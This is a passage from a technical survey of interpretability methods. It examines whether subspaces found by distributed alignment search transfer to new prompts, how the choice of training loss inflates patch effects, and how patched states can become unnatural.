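| Task | Original accuracy | Changes, with accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives an object | 98% | Chinese names (83%); rephrased question (71%) |
| Judging whether a price is within a range | 96% | Another currency sign (91%); typing errors (80%) |
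| Naming a city's country | 90% | Field labels in another language (86%); examples from one country (78%) |
| Multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test | 65% | Options called Alfa, Bravo and so on (60%); a misleading fifth option (55%) |
| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter when told to | 97% | Longer passages (96%); rephrased request (92%) |

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts with a subspace that DAS has learned from inputs the model answers correctly. Suppose the new input is a sentence in which the giver is the second person named. The researchers patch the subspace's value from this sentence into several familiar sentences that the model gets right. If the model has computed the giver's position, it should now answer each familiar sentence with the name of the first person in that sentence. The more often this happens, the higher the estimated probability that the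 model's answer to the new input is correct. A simpler version uses the probabilities of the expected words.

To use the method, the researchers need to know which value the variable should have. They infer this from the new input or from the model's answer to it. When they use the input, they already know the giver's position, which in this task is enough to work out the right answer. That makes the prediction easier than it would be for a question whose answer nobody knows.

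Huang and colleagues measured the predictions by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. A guess scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence in its output and with probes trained to detect wrong answers from its states. Four of the ten changes illustrate the results:

| Change | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence measure | Probe at the last prompt token |
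|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Another currency sign | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Field labels in another language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Misleading fifth option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% above the earlier baselines. Its advantage was largest where the change was most disruptive. In another test of the country task, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, the model was 89% accurate, and counterfactual simulation and confidence both scored about 0.93. With Surinamese cities, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored about 0.93.

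These results would be hard to explain if the subspaces were only task-specific fits. A frozen subspace can rank the answers this well only if it works better on new inputs that the model gets right than on those it gets wrong. When a patch from a particular input fails, the model probably hasn't computed the variable in its usual way on that input, and its answer is probably wrong. The failure is then evidence about the model's behaviour on that input and doesn't count against the subspace.

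This method takes its sources from the new context and its bases from the old one, so it differs slightly from testing transfer directly within the new context. It requires the variable's values to be interchangeable between the two contexts. A patch could fail this requirement even when the model answers correctly, but the high scores suggest that this was uncommon for most of the changes.

An average over all new inputs can hide this pattern. In an invented example, a model answers 71% of the new prompts correctly, and patches from those prompts succeed 95% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest. The overall score is 0.71 × 0.95 + 0.29 × 0.30, or about 0.76. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the subspace transfers imperfectly, even though it works for almost all the prompts the model answers correctly.

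This separation works only if the subspace comes after the point where the model goes wrong. Huang and colleagues found that subspaces with a higher IIA generally predict correctness better, but some in early layers had a high IIA and predicted it poorly. They suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, it might read a price correctly and then compare it wrongly with the limits. A subspace for the price would work equally well on right and wrong answers, while one for the result of the comparison would fail mostly on wrong ones. If two subspaces for the same variable have a similar IIA, they would prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

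## Can the search be changed so that it finds subspaces that transfer?

DAS chooses its directions solely by the patched network's answers on the training pairs, so the loss that scores those answers affects which directions it finds. Researchers have proposed several changes to the loss and the training data. There is evidence that most of these changes remove a suspected fault, but much less evidence that they improve scores in new contexts.

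### Why the usual loss overshoots

The usual loss, cross-entropy, reaches zero only when the patched network gives the predicted answer a probability of 1. Suppose the network gives that answer a probability of 0.7 when it runs on the source input without a patch. A patch that reproduces the 0.7 has a loss of 0.36, while one that raises the probability to 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. The search therefore favours patches that have larger effects than the network produces by itself.

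Tanyel and Ayvaz show how part of a state can supply such effects. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which gives the change in the score per unit of movement in each coordinate. The score is the log-odds of the source's answer over the base's. To first order, which means ignoring curvature, patching the whole state changes the score by w · Δ. Patching along one direction d of length 1 changes it by

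effect(d) ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

because the patch moves the state by d · Δ along d, and each unit of movement changes the score by w · d. Adding up these effects over a full set of perpendicular directions gives w · Δ again, since the sum is the same dot product worked out in rotated coordinates. This explains the earlier two-dimensional example, in which one part had a larger effect than the whole state because the rest moved the output back.

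The direction halfway between w and Δ has the largest effect. If the angle between them is θ, its effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the whole state, or 1.5 times at 60° and about 3.4 times at 80°. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the final state (the last layer's output at the last token) on tasks with two possible answers. Most of the change in the state there doesn't affect the choice between the two answers, so a search can find a direction with a much larger effect than the whole state.

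### Aiming at the whole-state effect

To test whether the loss causes the overshoot, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the final state of fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. They kept the random starting directions and changed only the loss. The alternative was

loss = average over pairs of (effect of the patch − effect of replacing the whole input)²

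which penalises an overshoot as much as a shortfall. At the final state, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. The table expresses effects as multiples of that effect and gives the range of the fourteen models' medians.

| Patch | Effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 1 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Direction trained with cross-entropy | 1.64–3.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
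| Direction trained with squared error | Close to 1 | 0.86–0.94 |

With cross-entropy, the effect overshot the whole-state effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where a single direction could. With squared error, the median distance from the whole-state effect was 3.0%. The overshoot therefore comes mainly from the choice of loss.

Inside the network, the effect of the whole input is usually too high a target for the loss, because a single location usually carries only part of that effect. In six small models, a squared error with this target still overshot the effect of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 of the input's effect, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead set the target to the effect of patching that location's whole state, the learned effect ended up close to it. The target must also suit the hypothesis, so pairs for the three-number sum would again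 have to agree on the third number.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only the directions trained with cross-entropy on changed prompts, so their results don't show whether the squared error improves transfer. They do show that the overshoot often transfers. In the two-name version of the task about who gave whom an object, directions trained on ten templates still overshot on five new ones in all 13 models tested. On held-out RAVEL prompts, directions overshot in 223 of the 224 cases where overshooting was possible. The loss can reward an excess that all inputs share, and such an excess remains when the inputs change.

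Larger changes to the prompts did weaken the directions' effects. The median effect was 0.45 times that of whole-state patching on an out-of-distribution set of grammatical constructions, and 0.83 times when a sentiment direction trained on one film-review template was tested on others. In about half of these cases, even the direction with the largest effect on the training prompts no longer beat whole-state patching on the new ones.

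Removing the overshoot could even lower the IIA in a new context, because an overshoot leaves a margin above the threshold at which the answer changes. Suppose a new context weakens every patch by 40%. A direction that had three times the whole-state effect still has 1.8 times the original whole-state effect, while a direction that had matched it falls to 0.6 times and may no longer change the answer. A fairer comparison would report log-odds as a share of the whole-state effect in the new context.

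A learned direction can also be wrong even when its effect is the right size. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that in Makelov and colleagues' copying network, patching along the spurious direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. The squared error is zero for both the spurious and the faithful direction, so it can't distinguish them.

### A check on learned effects

Whichever loss the search uses, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting its result:

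1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, with a confidence interval. Measure both the effect of patching the location alone and the effect it adds when one other region of the same layer is patched too, and use the larger of the two.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not treat it as stronger evidence about the location.
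3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the network uses the location.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the base run. A learned direction can make the last token attend more to the patched position even when patching the whole state does not. Their example uses Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". They again express effects as multiples of the effect of replacing the whole input.

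| Location | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Share removed by holding attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

Ranking by learned effects puts "cherished" at layer 10 above "sweet" at layer 8, but whole-state patching reverses the order. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations that Tanyel and Ayvaz examined in the six small models.

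The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair, so it is easy to repeat on the new prompts of a transfer test. If a frozen direction's effect falls from 3 times the whole-state effect to 1.5 times, the direction has lost only part of the effect it had beyond the whole-state effect.

### Matching the full output distribution

Bao and colleagues propose a different training target in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (2026), a paper on steering, or changing a model's behaviour by editing its states while it runs. They argue that steering methods are prone to overfitting and sometimes produce unnatural text because they use strong training objectives from fine-tuning. Their method, Concept DAS, keeps the patch used in DAS but trains it so that the patched network's next-word distribution matches that of the source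 run.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the mismatch by averaging how far two distributions are from their midpoint. In the earlier example, if there are only two possible words, the divergence is zero when the patched network gives the answer a probability of 0.7. It rises to about 0.10 at a probability of 0.99, although cross-entropy is lower there.

On AxBench, a large steering benchmark, Concept DAS did not always beat methods that train on preferences between outputs, though Bao and colleagues suggest that it may benefit more from larger models. These results are about control over a model's behaviour and don't settle whether the new loss finds genuine subspaces, because a method can steer well without finding a variable that the network uses.

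Tanyel and Ayvaz included the Concept DAS loss in their comparison. With this loss, the median effect at the final state was 0.91 to 1.06 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model, although single cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. Inside the six small models, subspaces trained with it changed the output at 3,720 locations where whole-state patching had no clear positive effect, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. Matching the source run's distribution is the wrong target at a location that carries little of the source's information, for the same reason that the full effect of the input is the wrong target there.

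### Keeping patched states natural

A patch combines coordinates from two runs, which can produce a state that never occurs naturally. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Satchel Grant and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the patched axes avoid this problem for every pair of states. They also examined three common kinds of intervention in language models, including Boundless DAS, and found that each produced states further from natural states than a comparison set of natural states was.

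Some of these departures are harmless. If the next step multiplies the state by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, it doesn't matter whether a patch sets it to 1 or 3. A departure becomes harmful when it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In the small network from the previous section, Grant and colleagues moved the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural states from the intended class. The normally inactive unit switched off again and the answer no longer changed as intended, which showed that the patch had worked only because the state was unnatural.

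Their remedy is an additional term in the loss. The high-level model specifies which values the variables should have after each swap. The researcher finds all recorded natural states with those values, averages them, and compares the patched state with this average inside each variable's subspace:

penalty = ½ × squared distance − ½ × cosine similarity

The total loss is the usual DAS loss plus ε times the penalty, where ε sets its strength.

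Grant and colleagues first tried an auxiliary loss on artificial states with two meaningful features and ten classes. They trained alignments on eight classes and tested them on a set that included the other two. The auxiliary loss reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.043 to 0.024. The IIA was 0.981 with the ordinary loss and 0.977 with the auxiliary one, a difference within the margin of error.

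A harder test split eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group. Alignments trained on one group had a higher IIA on the other when the search used the auxiliary loss. This is direct evidence that a changed loss can improve transfer, but the paper gives the size of the gain only in a chart. The line fitted to the 30 results mentioned in the previous section offers a rough guide:

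IIA ≈ 0.989 − 0.342 × distance

By this line, a 0.019 reduction in distance, as in the first experiment, would correspond to a gain of about 0.7 percentage points. The gain could be larger where patched states start further from natural ones.

In a language model, Grant and colleagues showed only that the auxiliary loss can reduce the fault. When they added it to Boundless DAS on the price task, the patched states moved closer to natural ones and accuracy did not fall. They had to generate extra inputs because prices vary almost continuously and few existing prompts had exactly the required values.

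The version that works inside each variable's subspace can also miss unnatural states. A patch sets the coordinates in the subspace to the source's values, which are natural, but their combination with the rest of the base state may not be, and the penalty doesn't measure that. In the earlier gender parasite example, if training includes only singular subjects, all natural states lie at (−3, −1) for men or (3, −1) for women. Patching a man's state from a woman's along the diagonal gives (0, 2), which is far from both. But the patched state and the source have the same reading along the diagonal, 1.41, so the penalty doesn't discourage the parasite. An earlier form of the loss compares complete states and would give a distance of 4.24 here.

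Researchers can also control where the search begins. To make training more stable, Feucht and colleagues start with directions in the space spanned by the training set's main directions of variation, using enough of these to cover at least 90% of the variance. This start should also leave fewer surplus directions. But it doesn't confine the search to that space, because gradient descent also pulls the subspace towards w, which may lie outside it.

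Strictly limiting the search to a few dimensions would have a stronger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz consider a state of 2,048 numbers with an angle of 80° between w and the natural change Δ. They calculate that restricting the search to eight dimensions, the direction of Δ and seven random ones, lowers the largest possible effect from 3.38 to 1.03 times the whole-state effect. The reduction would probably be smaller in a real network, because the main directions of variation may include some that steer the output.

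### Training on several contexts

Another approach is to leave the loss unchanged and train on more contexts. In the earlier delivery-fee example, a second context with varying fees would have let the search separate the price from the surplus direction.

The clearest evidence that changing the search helps comes from linear probes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses them to read from a model's states whether an answer is correct. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, where random guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers retrained the probes on each dataset, they found a readable signal in all of them, so the information was available but along other directions.

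They then trained on three datasets together and tested on the one left out. In Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the AUC on science and common-sense questions rose by 23 to 42 percentage points. In three GPT-2 models, it rose by at most 5.2 points, so adding datasets doesn't always produce a shared direction.

A probe can succeed along a direction the network never uses, so these gains may not carry over to patches. Boguraev and colleagues trained DAS on several grammatical constructions at once, but they did not directly test whether the additional constructions improved transfer. A direct test would train one subspace on a single context and another on several, with the same total number of pairs for each, and score both on a context that neither search used.

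Joint training favours whatever the training contexts have in common, which may be an output direction. In the arithmetic experiments by Juan and colleagues, text and image prompts share the directions that select the next digit. A joint search on both formats could lower its loss by relying on those directions. Including a context with different output words would make it harder to rely on them.

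### The cost in test contexts

A context used to train a subspace cannot also serve as an independent test of it. A researcher with four contexts who trains on one has three left for testing, while training on three leaves only one. Leaving out each context in turn allows a test on all four, but each test applies to a different subspace. Any two of these subspaces share two of their three training contexts, so four passes are not four independent confirmations. If the researcher then trains a final subspace on all four contexts, none is left to test it.

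A pass also becomes weaker evidence, because joint training favours spurious subspaces that work in several contexts. In the earlier invented example, a pass multiplied the odds in favour of a genuine variable by 8. Suppose joint training raises the share of genuine variables that pass from 80% to 90%, and the share of task-specific fits that pass from 10% to 40%. The subspaces now transfer more often, but a pass multiplies the odds by only 2.25. For the test to be demanding again, the held-out context has to differ from the training contexts in something those contexts all share, such as the answer words or the kind of question.

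A held-out context is no longer an independent test of transfer if its score is used to choose ε, the number of directions or the layer. With four contexts, one workable plan is to train on two, choose these settings on the third, and test on the fourth only after everything else is fixed.
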